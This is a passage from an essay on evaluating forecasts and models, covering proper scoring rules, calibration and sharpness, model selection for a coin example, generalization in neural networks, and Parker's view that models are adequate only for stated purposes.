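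which is lowest when q = 1. So this rule rewards claiming to be certain, as the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) point out.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, squares the distance. Someone who believes the probability is p and announces q expects a penalty of

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q = p. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Its expected value is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which has zero slope only where p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which again means q = p. The table shows the expected penalties for the forecaster who believes 60%, with the logarithmic score in bits (base-2 logarithms).

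| Announced chance of heads | Plain distance | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.42 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 | Infinite |

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect to do best by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits John McCarthy with first stating the condition clearly, in 1956. It is easy to propose a rule that fails this condition. Yudkowsky's essay subtracts the probability given to the actual outcome from one, squares the difference, and pays one minus that square. A reader showed in *Question on math in “A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation”* that this works for two outcomes but not for three. With beliefs of 50%,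 30% and 20%, a forecaster who states them averages 0.600, while one who announces about 61%, 35% and 3% averages 0.613. The full Brier score avoids this problem by adding up the squared errors on all the outcomes, including those that didn't happen.

Yudkowsky prefers the logarithmic score because it doesn't depend on how we divide up the events. A forecaster who gives 60% to one event, and 25% to a second given the first, has given 15% to the pair. The logarithms of 0.6 and 0.25 add up to the logarithm of 0.15, so scoring the forecasts separately or together gives the same total.

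Two proper scores can still disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better, even with unlimited data. Suppose the village bus breaks down on one day in ten. One forecaster always gives a breakdown a 0.1% chance, and another always gives it 30%. The first has the better average Brier score, 0.10 against 0.13, but the worse average logarithmic score, 1.00 bits against 0.64, because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes giving a very low probability to something that then happens. Waghmare and Ziegel conclude that the score has to suit the application.

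### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Anyone can be calibrated on yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin for each answer and claiming 50% confidence. Suppose one person does this for ten questions, and another answers the same questions with 90% confidence each time but gets only eight right. The second person is overconfident but still deserves the better score, because they gave the correct set of answers a probability of about 0.4%, while the coin-tosser gave it 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. If the second person had claimed 80% confidence each time, that probability would have been about 0.7%.

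The second person's average penalty under the Brier score is 0.17, of which 0.01 comes from saying 90% when the right figure was 80%. The other 0.16 would remain after correcting the overconfidence. The coin-tosser's average penalty is 0.25, none of it from miscalibration. Someone who hears many forecasts can correct for the second person's overconfidence by reading "90%" as "80%", but no such adjustment would make the coin-tosser's answers informative.

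Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the probabilities are, whatever then happens. To show why calibration isn't enough, they simulated 10,000 days of weather. Each day the computer drew a number for the current state of the atmosphere, and then an outcome scattered around it. Four imaginary forecasters gave a probability distribution for each outcome:

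- The ideal forecaster knew the state of the atmosphere and how outcomes scatter around it.
- The climatological forecaster ignored the day's state and always gave the long-run distribution.
- The unfocused forecaster mixed the ideal forecast equally with a copy of it shifted up or down at random.
- Hamill's forecaster, named after a meteorologist, passed each day's task to one of three students. One aimed too high, one too low, and one was too unsure.

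| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% ranges | Average width of those ranges | Logarithmic score (natural logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 |

A standard calibration check hardly distinguished the four, even though each of Hamill's students was wrong in a consistent way. The widths and the logarithmic scores both ranked them correctly. A proper score doesn't need the two-stage rule, because it penalizes both miscalibration and needless vagueness.

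Gneiting and colleagues only conjectured that the sharpest calibrated forecast is always the ideal one. They also constructed forecasters who meet one definition of calibration but are sharper than the ideal forecaster, so the conjecture needs a stricter definition. Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, objected that their definitions of "calibration" and "ideal forecast" were not general enough.

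### A fair coin or an unknown one

The same scores can compare models with free parameters. Suppose a coin lands HHTHTHHTHT, which is six heads and four tails. In one model, the coin is fair. In the other, the coin has some fixed chance of heads, θ, and every value of θ from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the first toss.

The fair-coin model gives this sequence a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024, which is about 0.00098. The unknown-bias model fits best with θ = 0.6, and with that setting it gives the sequence about 0.0012. It would win a contest of best fits. But nobody knew beforehand that θ would be 0.6, and the model also allowed values such as 0.05 that make the sequence almost impossible. The marginal likelihood is the average over all the values the model allowed, weighted by how likely each seemed beforehand:

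∫₀¹ θ⁶(1 − θ)⁴ dθ = 6! 4! / 11! = 1/2,310.

By this measure, the fair-coin model beats the unknown-bias model by 2.26 to 1, with no separate penalty for the latter's free parameter. The unknown-bias model loses because it gives every number of heads from zero to ten the same chance, 1 in 11, or about 9%. The fair-coin model gives 21% to six heads and only 1% to nine.

If nine of the ten tosses had been heads, the flexible unknown-bias model would have scored better. It gives any particular sequence with nine heads a probability of 1/110, about nine times the 1/1,024 that the fair-coin model gives every sequence.

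The marginal likelihood is also the product of the probabilities a model assigns to each toss's outcome, given only the earlier tosses. Under the unknown-bias model, after h heads in n tosses, the probability that the next toss is heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). For the sequence above, the probabilities are 1/2 for the first head, 2/3 for the second, 1/4 for the tail that follows, and so on. The ten probabilities multiply to 1/2,310. Comparing marginal likelihoods is therefore the same as comparing the total logarithmic scores of these predictions.

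The penalty for flexibility depends on the range of values the model allowed. If the second model had confined θ to between 0.4 and 0.6, it would still have had one free parameter, but it would have lost by only 1.04 to 1 with six heads and won by only 1.4 to 1 with nine. The philosopher John Norton argues in a chapter called *Model Selection* that there is no universal principle in favour of simplicity, and that arguments from simplicity depend on background facts. Here, those facts concern how coins are made and who might have tampered with this one.

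### AIC, cross-validation and description length

Many researchers don't want to specify in advance how likely each parameter value is. The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, requires only the best fit and the number of parameters. It is

AIC = 2p − 2 ln L,

where p is the number of free parameters and L is the probability of the data at the best-fitting values. Lower is better. The aim is to estimate how well the fitted model will predict new data from the same source, judged by the logarithmic score. On average, each parameter gains about half a unit of log probability on the old data by matching accidents, and loses about half a unit on new data for the same reason. This is why AIC takes off one unit of ln L per parameter before doubling.

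Cross-validation measures predictive performance directly. For the coin, we can predict each toss from the other nine. In a small sample like this, using the best fit can fail badly. If nine of the ten tosses are heads and we leave out the only tail, the best fit to the rest is a coin that always lands heads. It gives the missing tail zero probability, so its logarithmic penalty is infinite. If we use the (h + 1)/(n + 2) rule instead, the product of the forecast probabilities is exactly the likelihood of the best fit to all n tosses times (n/(n + 1))ⁿ. That factor is 0.386 for ten tosses and 0.368 for a thousand. AIC in effect multiplies the best fit's likelihood by 1/e, also 0.368, so the two methods agree closely when there is plenty of data.

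Minimum description length treats a model as a code for sending the data and selects the model with the shortest total message. With the fair-coin model, the sender needs ten bits, one per toss. With the unknown-bias model, the sender can first state the number of heads, which takes log₂ 11 or 3.46 bits, and then say which of the 210 sequences with six heads occurred, which takes 7.71 more. The total is 11.17 bits, so the fair-coin model gives the shorter message. Only ten sequences have nine heads, so with nine heads the unknown-bias model needs just 6.78 bits and gives the shorter message. This particular code gives the same answer as the marginal likelihood, because 11 × 210 = 2,310.

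Jorma Rissanen developed a version that needs no prior probabilities. It divides a model's best fit to the actual sequence by the sum of its best fits to all 1,024 possible sequences. The sum is 1 for the fair-coin model and 4.66 for the unknown-bias model. Like restrictiveness, this sum depends on what the model could have fitted.

The table shows how strongly each method favours its preferred model. I've added a third case, with 530 heads in 1,000 tosses, because the methods favour different models there.

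| Method | 6 heads in 10 | 9 heads in 10 | 530 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit alone | Unknown bias, 1.2 to 1 | Unknown bias, 40 to 1 | Unknown bias, 6.1 to 1 |
| Marginal likelihood | Fair, 2.3 to 1 | Unknown bias, 9.3 to 1 | Fair, 4.2 to 1 |
| AIC | Fair, 2.2 to 1 | Unknown bias, 15 to 1 | Unknown bias, 2.2 to 1 |
| Cross-validation | Fair, 2.1 to 1 | Unknown bias, 15 to 1 | Unknown bias, 2.2 to 1 |
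| Rissanen's description length | Fair, 3.8 to 1 | Unknown bias, 8.5 to 1 | Fair, 6.7 to 1 |

In the last column, the marginal likelihood includes the poor forecasts that the unknown-bias model made at the start, when its user knew nothing about the coin. AIC and cross-validation ignore those forecasts because they estimate how well the model will predict now that it has been fitted to 1,000 tosses. Someone about to bet on the next toss should care about this future performance. Assuming a fair coin lowers the expected log score by 0.0018 per toss if the true chance of heads is 53%, while using an estimate from 1,000 tosses lowers it by only about 0.0005 on average if the coin is fair.

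Someone who wants to know whether the coin is fair has reason to prefer the marginal likelihood. If the coin is fair, AIC and this form of cross-validation will select the unknown-bias model about 16% of the time, however many tosses there are, while the marginal likelihood will eventually select the fair-coin model consistently. Navarro notes in *Between the devil and the deep blue sea* that statisticians have known about this weakness of cross-validation since 1993.

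Other methods also fail in odd ways. Navarro used an approximate form of description length to compare two formulas for forgetting, y = ae^(−bt) and y = ae^(−bt^w). The first is the second with w fixed at 1, so it can't be more flexible, but the criterion gave it a higher complexity score. Navarro doesn't conclude that counting parameters is better, because AIC, which does that, also has many flaws.

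### Predicting and accommodating

Scientists often give a theory more credit for predicting a result than for accommodating one they already knew. The coin example suggests why. Suppose someone sees HHTHTHHTHT and then proposes that the coin is rigged to produce exactly that sequence. This theory gives the data a probability of 1, which is 1,024 times the probability under the fair-coin model.

But suppose we had thought beforehand that there was a 1% chance of the coin being rigged to produce some fixed sequence. That 1% is divided among all 1,024 possible sequences. The ten tosses rule out every rigged-coin theory but one, and the remaining theory now has a probability of 1%, so we have learned nothing about whether the coin is rigged. If the next ten tosses repeat the sequence, the odds that it is rigged rise to about 10 to 1.

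The second set of tosses did what the first couldn't, but someone who saw all twenty tosses at once, and divided the 1% in the same way, would also arrive at 10 to 1. Predicting the tosses therefore has an advantage over fitting a theory to them afterwards only when people forget to count the other theories they could have proposed. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, similarly suggest that, in science generally, accommodating data is a bad method only when the scientist fails to guard against overfitting.

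Outsiders usually can't tell whether a scientist has struck a reasonable balance between fit and simplicity, so a theory's success on data that its author didn't use is evidence that the author did. The strength of this evidence depends on how often theorists overfit. If they rarely do, prediction deserves little extra credit. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that accommodation, or fitting a theory to data already known, has a merit of its own.

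Philosophers also disagree about what counts as prediction. Early writers held that a theory predicted only what people observed after it was proposed. By that definition, Einstein accommodated Mercury's orbit rather than predicted it, since astronomers had known about the discrepancy for decades. If the risk is overfitting, though, the test should be whether he adjusted his theory to match the orbit, and general relativity had no free parameter he could have used for that.

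### When every candidate is false

All these methods select from a list of models, and every model on the list may be false. As data accumulate, the marginal likelihood will usually overwhelmingly favour the model whose advance predictions diverge least from what happens, even if all the models are bad.

Navarro shows how strange the result can be. Suppose a coin lands heads in 999 tosses out of 1,000. The law "this coin always lands heads" gives that record a probability of zero. The unknown-bias model gives it 1/(1,000 × 1,001), or about one in a million, so it wins by an infinite margin. Any sensible scientist would say that the law is almost right, and that the winning model initially put as much weight on "always tails" as on "always heads".

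Navarro calls this example silly because the law's obvious fault is that it doesn't allow for error. But the scientist has to decide how much error to allow. The law wins by 368 to 1 if it permits exceptions 0.1% of the time, but loses by 2.3 to 1 if it permits them 1% of the time. Navarro suspects that real comparisons often depend on auxiliary assumptions of this kind, which the researchers have no strong views about.

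A larger difficulty is that all the methods assume new data will come from the same source as the old. Michael Lee and Navarro asked people to rate the similarity of nine items, which combined three shapes with three colours. The statistically best description placed the items in a space with four dimensions, but models that used it accounted very poorly for how people sorted the same items into categories. People sorting the items paid attention to features such as whether an item was a circle, which the four dimensions didn't represent separately. A description with six yes-or-no features worked better. Cross-validation on the similarity ratings would not have revealed this.

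In a later study of how people generalize from examples, Navarro and colleagues listed the qualitative patterns in people's judgements, such as two curves crossing when people saw more examples. They then checked whether the model produced each pattern under most of its parameter settings, and mostly ignored the numerical fit. A pattern that appears under any settings must come from the model's structure. This method tests constraint as well as accuracy, but it doesn't produce a single score.

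Shmueli's distinction between explaining and predicting applies to these scores too. Del Giudice (2024) calls using models tuned for prediction to explain things, without considering the tradeoffs of that tuning, the "Prediction-Explanation Fallacy."

### Networks that can fit random labels

Large neural networks seem to refute the idea that a useful model must rule things out. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on randomly labeled pictures, and the networks learned to match the labels perfectly. When the same kind of network was trained on the real labels, it also predicted the labels of new pictures well. A model that can match random labels has the highest possible Rademacher complexity, so the guarantees that Ellis and Neff connect with restrictiveness put no useful limit on its error with new data.

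One response is that a network that predicts well hasn't overfitted, if overfitting means fitting accidents in the data in a way that harms prediction. *What is overfitting* (2021) points out that the puzzle arises only for people who expect simpler models to predict better, but warns against using a definition to dismiss it. That expectation has served statisticians well, and it still needs a defence or a replacement.

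Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, offers a replacement. He argues that a model needn't exclude any possibility as long as it prefers some to others, which he calls a soft inductive bias. His main example is a polynomial, a sum of powers of x, with 150 as the highest power. A computer chooses the coefficients w_j to minimize

misfit to the data + Σ γ^j w_j², with γ greater than 1.

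The penalty grows with the power j, so a curve uses high powers only if the data can't be matched without them. The procedure returns a straight line when the points lie on one, but it can also fit pure noise exactly. Wilson compared a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty to a quadratic and to an unpenalized 15th-order polynomial. The penalized polynomial did as well as or better than both for every amount of data and every level of complexity tested.

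We can build a coin model in the same way by giving half the initial probability to a fair coin and spreading the other half evenly over every possible bias. This model excludes nothing, but with six heads in ten tosses it loses to the fair-coin model by only 1.4 to 1, and with nine heads it beats the fair-coin model by 5 to 1. It always does at least half as well as the better of the two original models. The original unknown-bias model did badly with six heads because it gave no extra probability to biases near one half.

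Wilson finds the same mistake in a well-known textbook, which reports that the marginal likelihood favours polynomials of intermediate order. This happens because the textbook's model treats large coefficients as no less likely on high powers than on low ones. If the model instead made large coefficients less likely on higher powers, the marginal likelihood could favour a polynomial of any order, however high.

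He also gives a guarantee that depends on preferences and not on everything the model could fit. Suppose someone assigns each possible fitted model h a prior probability P(h) before seeing the data. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error on old data + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where n is the number of examples and both errors are shares of wrong answers. If the prior favours models that a computer can store in a small file, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly the number of bits in the compressed file times 0.69.

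Suppose n is 50,000 and δ is 5%. A network that compresses to 1,000 bytes will make errors on new pictures at most 24 percentage points more often than on the training pictures. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels from ten categories typically needs a file of at least 166,000 bits (about 21,000 bytes), since random labels can't be compressed further. The formula then adds more than 100 points, so it sets no useful limit on errors. The guarantee therefore distinguishes a network that has found a pattern from one that has memorized noise, even if both have the same design and fit their data perfectly. Wilson reports that researchers have used such methods to show, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters would misclassify at most 16.6% of new pictures on a standard test. He also cites a 2025 paper by Marc Finzi and colleagues that extends the approach to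 large language models.

A flexible model with no preference among the fits available to it still can't predict well. If every possible labelling of the pictures were equally likely, no method could predict new labels better than any other. Popper's critics and admirers were right that something has to constrain a model, but the constraint can be a preference for some of the available fits over others. For example, the AI agent that Fudenberg, Gao and You tested on lotteries (2026) was very flexible but still chose a simple economic model for people's real answers. Measuring only what a model could have fitted would not reveal such a preference.

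Preferences are harder to inspect than prohibitions. Anyone who reads the law that planets move in circles can say what would refute it, but researchers have to train a network to find out how much it compresses its data. The guarantee also covers only new examples from the same source, so it wouldn't have helped Lucas's forecasters predict the effects of a new policy.

It also doesn't explain why training tends to find compressible networks. Bigger networks often end up more compressible than smaller ones, so a trained network with more parameters can take up less memory. In a related pattern called double descent, as researchers add parameters, errors on new data fall, rise until the model can just fit the training data exactly, and then fall again. The bus passenger's model, with twenty parameters for twenty mornings, was at the point where errors tend to peak. *Understanding the Double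 Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) attributes the second fall to well-chosen preferences among the many parameter settings that fit perfectly. Wilson thinks simple solutions may occupy a growing share of all possible settings as a network gets larger, which would make them easier to find. He cites experiments in which researchers drew settings at random until one fit the data, and found that the resulting networks predicted new data about as well as normally trained ones. He still considers it an open question why training tends to find simple solutions.

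## Usefulness for a stated purpose

A grocer and a regulator can reasonably prefer different models of cereal sales because they want to know different things. Parker (2020) holds in *Model Evaluation* that a model is good or bad only for a particular purpose, and that evaluating it means finding out which purposes it can serve.

### Models that nobody can verify

Parker starts from a 1994 article in *Science* by Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz. Engineers and regulators, including those planning to bury nuclear waste, often called their computer models "verified" or "validated". Oreskes and her co-authors objected that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, if verifying means establishing that the model is true.

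The main reason Oreskes and her co-authors gave was that natural systems are open. In arithmetic, the premises of a proof contain everything relevant to the conclusion. A groundwater model needs figures for how easily water passes through the rock at every point, but geologists drill a few boreholes and estimate the rest. If the model then gets the water level in a well wrong, the fault may lie in the equations, the estimates or the measurement. Oreskes and her co-authors compared this to a case where someone promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but she goes out because her mother has died. Her promise was sincere, but she hadn't thought to make an exception for a death in the family.

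Getting one result right proves little about a model's other results, because errors can cancel. In a simple aquifer, the steady water levels depend on how fast rain soaks in, divided by how easily the rock carries water. A modeller who sets both figures at twice their true values will still match the level in every well, but will calculate that leaking waste reaches the river in half the true time.

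Oreskes and her co-authors accepted that a good match with observations partially confirms a model. Parker thinks even this concedes too much. Modellers usually know that their model is false, because they put the idealizations in themselves, so a good match can't show that it is true. And people who think a model is reliable in general may use it for something it can't do, such as trusting its travel times because it got the well levels right. Parker recommends testing the narrower claim that the model is adequate for a particular purpose.

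### Adequate for whom, and when

Parker defines two kinds of adequacy. A model is adequate in a single instance if someone who uses it on that occasion achieves their purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve their purpose. The required likelihood can depend on how much is at stake.

The statement "It comes at 8:12" was adequate for the passenger on the morning when the village bus came at 8:14, but it isn't adequate for her everyday use. The bus's arrival time varies so much that if she always reaches the stop at 8:11, she will miss it on about 37% of mornings. If she always arrives five minutes before the stated time, she will miss it on about 5%. The same statement about the same bus is much more useful to her when she allows those five minutes.

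Parker describes a type of use by specifying the user, the method and the background circumstances. Her example is a computer model of storm surge, the rise in sea level that a hurricane causes. Its developers want forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center to use it to predict correctly whether the sea will pass a dangerous level at certain places within 48 hours. The claim that the model is adequate applies when those forecasters use it, following their usual procedure, with the power on and a climate like today's. It doesn't apply to a town council that runs the same model on guessed wind speeds.

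A model has to suit its target, user, method, circumstances and purpose together, because how it should represent the target can depend on the other four. Very accurate equations may explain nothing to people who can't pick out the important terms. A weather model with a false assumption may predict well with one method of estimating today's weather and badly with another, because the assumption magnifies the second method's errors.

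Parker also describes a model that Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues evaluated in 2014 for comparing water policies in the Rhine delta up to 2100. They had to try many policies under many possible climates within a five-year programme, so they chose a fast model and accepted inaccuracies too small to affect the decisions. A more accurate model that took a month per run would have been too slow to be useful to them.

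Parker speaks of fitness when a purpose allows degrees of success. If one geography lesson nearly always teaches students a little and another nearly always teaches them a lot, both may be adequate, but the second is fitter.

### Testing for adequacy

An evaluator can check how accurately a model represents its target one feature at a time, but often can't judge its adequacy for a purpose that way, because errors in one part may offset errors in another. Weather services correct their models' known biases after each run, so a bias that makes a model less accurate needn't make it less useful.

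Evaluators can sometimes test adequacy directly by using the model repeatedly and counting successes. Twenty successes in twenty randomly chosen trials make a true success rate below 86% implausible at the usual 5% level. Ruling out a rate below 99% takes about 300 successes without a failure. Waiting for real cases is unacceptable when a model predicts where radioactive material will go after a nuclear accident. Climate scientists can't directly test most of their projections, because they model many possible paths of greenhouse gas emissions and at most one will happen.

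In such cases, evaluators look at how the model performs in similar situations and how it is built. If a model correctly predicts how other material spreads over flat land, that is weak support for using it in the hills around a reactor. A climate model with no ocean currents can't show how the currents will change, and we can know this without running it. Friedman denied that inspecting a model's assumptions was a separate test of it. On Parker's account, inspecting them can provide strong evidence about what the model is good for, and sometimes the best evidence available.

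She admits that evaluators have no agreed way to combine all this. Haasnoot and colleagues asked a series of questions about their model, answered yes to each, and concluded that it was adequate, but they didn't explain why those answers were enough.

The philosopher Joel Katzav has objected that the standard is no help because we can't tell whether climate models are adequate for long-range prediction. Parker replies that we can try an easier purpose, such as identifying which changes in climate are real possibilities. If we can't tell whether a model is adequate for anything we care about, she thinks that is an unfortunate limit of our knowledge, not a flaw in the standard.

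Another objection is that scientists sometimes just want an accurate representation. Parker answers that accurate representation can itself be the purpose. Her answer is fair, but it makes her view harder to disagree with, because someone who values accuracy above everything could accept the view and always name accuracy as the purpose. The remaining disagreement is about what to aim for when nobody has named a purpose.

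Critics also worry that Parker blames models for their users' failings, since a nearly perfect model might fail only because the person using it doesn't understand it. She replies that she would call the model inadequate only for that use, and that the best remedy may be to train the user. Others expect accuracy to be all that matters once computers are fast enough. Parker grants that highly accurate models suit many purposes, but faster computers won't remove the limits on what people can understand.

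### Three ways for a forecast to be good

In *What Is a Good Forecast?*, Murphy (1993) found that weather forecasters and their users disagreed about what "good" meant, and he separated three meanings. Consistency is how closely a forecast matches the forecaster's own best judgement. Quality is how closely forecasts match what happens. Value is what users gain or lose by acting on the forecasts.

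Proper scoring rules reward consistency, but outsiders can rarely check it because they see only the published forecast. Brooks and Doswell (1996), for example, could not assess consistency when they evaluated a set of weather forecasts.

A forecast's value depends partly on who uses it. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote Murphy's remark that "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value" but acquire it by influencing decisions. A forecast of rain is worth nothing to someone who always carries an umbrella. It is worth more to someone who can prepare for rain, has a lot to lose from getting wet, and would otherwise know little about the weather.

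*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts a dispute from 1884 that shows how far the quality and value of forecasts can diverge. John Finley reported that more than 95% of his tornado forecasts for the United States had been right. Of the 2,803 forecasts, 2,680 were correct forecasts of no tornado. He forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times, while another 23 tornadoes came without a warning. The geologist Grove Karl Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time, compared with 96.6% for Finley.

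Gilbert's imaginary forecaster would also have been useless, since nobody could have used his forecasts to prepare for a tornado. In the same year, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed comparing what a correct warning saves with what a false alarm costs. Finley gave 28 correct warnings and 72 false alarms, so acting on his warnings was worthwhile if a correct one saved more than about 2.6 times the cost of a false alarm.

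### Two flood models

Suppose the river beside a shop will flood on five out of 100 days. Putting up barriers for a day costs the shopkeeper 1 and prevents all damage. An unprotected flood costs 10, so barriers are worth putting up whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%.

Model A gives every day a 5% chance of flooding. This is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is

(5 × 0.95² + 95 × 0.05²)/100 = 0.0475.

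Model B gives a 60% chance on 20 days, which include all five floods, and 0% on the rest. It is overconfident, because floods come on only 25% of the days with warnings, and its Brier score is worse:

(5 × 0.4² + 15 × 0.6²)/100 = 0.062.

But a shopkeeper who relies on model A never puts up barriers and pays 50 for the five floods, while one who relies on model B puts them up on 20 days and pays 20.

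Suppose a neighbour would lose only 2 in a flood. Barriers are worth putting up only if the chance of a flood is above 50%. If the neighbour trusts model B's 60%, they still put the barriers up on 20 days and pay 20, whereas relying on model A would have cost 10.

We can recalibrate model B by replacing each 60% forecast with 25%. This improves its Brier score to 0.0375, the best of the three. The costs are then as follows.

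| Cost of an unprotected flood | Total cost with model A | Total cost with model B | Total cost with model B recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 100 | 20 | 20 |

In the last row, even a 5% chance justifies barriers, so someone relying on model A puts them up every day.

Nobody does worse with the recalibrated model than with either of the others, whatever a flood costs. This suggests that model B was useful because it correctly limited floods to those 20 days. The false figure of 60% helped no one and harmed people who would lose between about 1.7 and 4 in a flood.

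Model A has a better Brier score than the original model B because the score reflects an average over many possible users, as Murphy showed in 1966. Suppose that shops differ in what barriers cost them, and that these costs are spread evenly between nothing and the full cost of a flood. Then the Brier score is proportional to how much more the shops pay, on average, than they would with perfect foresight. Model B is better for shops whose barriers cost less than 25% of the cost of a flood, model A is better for those between 25% and 60%, and the choice makes no difference for the rest. The first shop's barriers cost 10% of the cost of a flood, so the average is a poor guide to which model its owner should use. The logarithmic score weights users differently, and model B does better on it, with 0.24 bits against 0.29 for model A.

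A shopkeeper who knew only that floods come on 5% of days would pay 50. Perfect foresight would cut that cost to 5. The recalibrated model cuts it to 20, so it saves 30 of the 45 that perfect foresight would save.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms describes a theorem that a decision-maker who learns something before choosing can never expect to do worse as a result, provided that the learning is free and the decision-maker updates as a Bayesian should. The proof works because, whatever we learn, we can still do what we would have done anyway, and we change course only when the alternative looks better.

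The theorem concerns what people expect given their own beliefs, so free information can make them worse off if it comes with false probabilities. The neighbour who believed model B expected 12 floods on the 20 warning days, and so expected to spend 20 on barriers to prevent damage of 24. The barriers actually prevented damage of 10.

The flood models also show why Murphy wanted forecasters to state their uncertainty. Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes his view that ignoring uncertainty generally causes the largest possible loss of quality and value. Suppose a forecaster believes the recalibrated model but is allowed to announce only "flood" or "no flood". Announcing "flood" on the 20 days would cost the neighbour an extra 10, while announcing "no flood" would cost the first shopkeeper an extra 30. If the forecaster could announce "25%" instead, both would avoid these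 extra costs.

### Beliefs that pay in comfort, standing or motivation

Yudkowsky argued that beliefs should tell us what to expect, and some of his critics reply that beliefs can be useful in other ways. Someone with a fatal illness may be happier expecting to recover. A member of a sect may keep her friends by believing its doctrines, and a new writer who overrates his talent may finish a book he would otherwise have abandoned.

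Under Parker's definition, a comforting falsehood can be adequate if the purpose is comfort. But Lusk and Elliott (2022) explain in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment* that a claim of adequacy for a purpose is itself true or false. If believing in a coming recovery comforts a patient, the belief may be adequate for comfort, but the comfort isn't evidence that the patient will recover. Lusk and Elliott call it "wishful thinking" to treat a hypothesis as true because it helps someone achieve their goals.

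A common reply to the critics is that such benefits rest on deception. Suppose the shopkeeper enjoys believing that no flood will come, and that this peace of mind is worth 0.2 a day, or 20 in total. Because of the belief, the shopkeeper never puts up barriers and pays 30 more than with the recalibrated model. The belief therefore leaves the shopkeeper 10 worse off, but working this out requires knowing the real chance of a flood. A shopkeeper who knew that chance would lose the comforting belief, so anyone else who knows it has to keep it from the shopkeeper. Standing in the sect often depends on deception too, because the sect accepts members on the assumption that they think its doctrines are true, and would probably think less of someone who admitted to believing them in order to belong.

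I think this reply is right about people who try to choose their beliefs for the benefits, or choose them for others. It doesn't cover someone who happens to hold a comforting falsehood. A tenant on the top floor, who owns nothing that a flood could damage, loses nothing by believing that no flood will come, and nobody has deceived him. So a belief can be useful without being true or carrying any true information. But the tenant has been lucky, and if he later rents the shop, the same belief will start to cost him money.

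A model meant to motivate is harder to assess, because believing it can help make it true. The philosopher William James imagined a mountaineer who has to leap across a gap and will fall if he doubts himself. Suppose instead that confident climbers succeed 80% of the time and doubtful ones 50%. A climber can then correctly believe that he will probably succeed if he jumps with confidence. He needs a false belief only if he must feel certain of success to have that 80% chance.

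Sometimes people can get the benefit without the deception. In a 2010 trial, Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues gave pills to patients with irritable bowel syndrome, telling them that the pills were placebos and that placebos can help. After three weeks, 59% of these patients reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of those who received no pills. The trial had only 80 patients, and they judged their own symptoms knowing which group they were in.

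### Changing purposes and many users

If the shopkeeper installs pumps that cut the cost of a flood from 10 to 2, using the original model B wastes money instead of saving it. A judgement that a model is adequate applies only to the purpose it was made for. Parker counts this as an advantage of her view, because it discourages people from relying on past successes at a different task. But it is also a reason to want more accuracy than the present purpose requires, since people seldom know everything they will later want from a model. The recalibrated model was no better than the original for the shopkeeper's first purpose, but it would still have been useful after the pumps were installed.

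A related difficulty is that one claim can serve many users at once. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how sure we need to be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. One of his examples was the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Lusk and Elliott explain that we should demand more evidence if the buckles are for seat belts than if they are for trouser belts.

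Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists can't accept or reject a hypothesis on behalf of everyone who might use it. A doctor deciding whether to give a child the polio vaccine and a vet deciding whether to give it to a monkey face different risks, so a single verdict on the vaccine's safety can't suit both. Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Lusk and Elliott would instead write a separate claim for each purpose, such as "This hypothesis is adequate for making seat belts". A scientist could then affirm one claim and deny another without seeming to contradict herself.

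Jeffrey's proposal seems better when a calibrated probability is available, because the forecaster doesn't need to know what a flood would cost each shop. But many useful models don't supply such a probability. Nobody can summarize the Rhine delta model in a single probability, and a planner considering using it elsewhere needs to know what Haasnoot and colleagues tested it for.

### When "useful" becomes an excuse

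People can also appeal to usefulness to excuse a bad model. Times and Seasons' *Three Types of Goodness and Truth* (2017) describes how some people responded to evidence that forecasts for public transport projects are overwhelmingly biased by arguing that accuracy was unimportant, or less important than other considerations. In a 2005 study by Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues, rail projects carried, on average, only about half the passengers forecast.

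An inflated forecast may be very useful to a company that wants to build a railway, but not to a council deciding whether the railway is worth building. Parker's standard makes this difference clear because we have to name the user and the purpose to apply it. If the forecasters don't believe their own figures, the forecast also fails Murphy's test of consistency.

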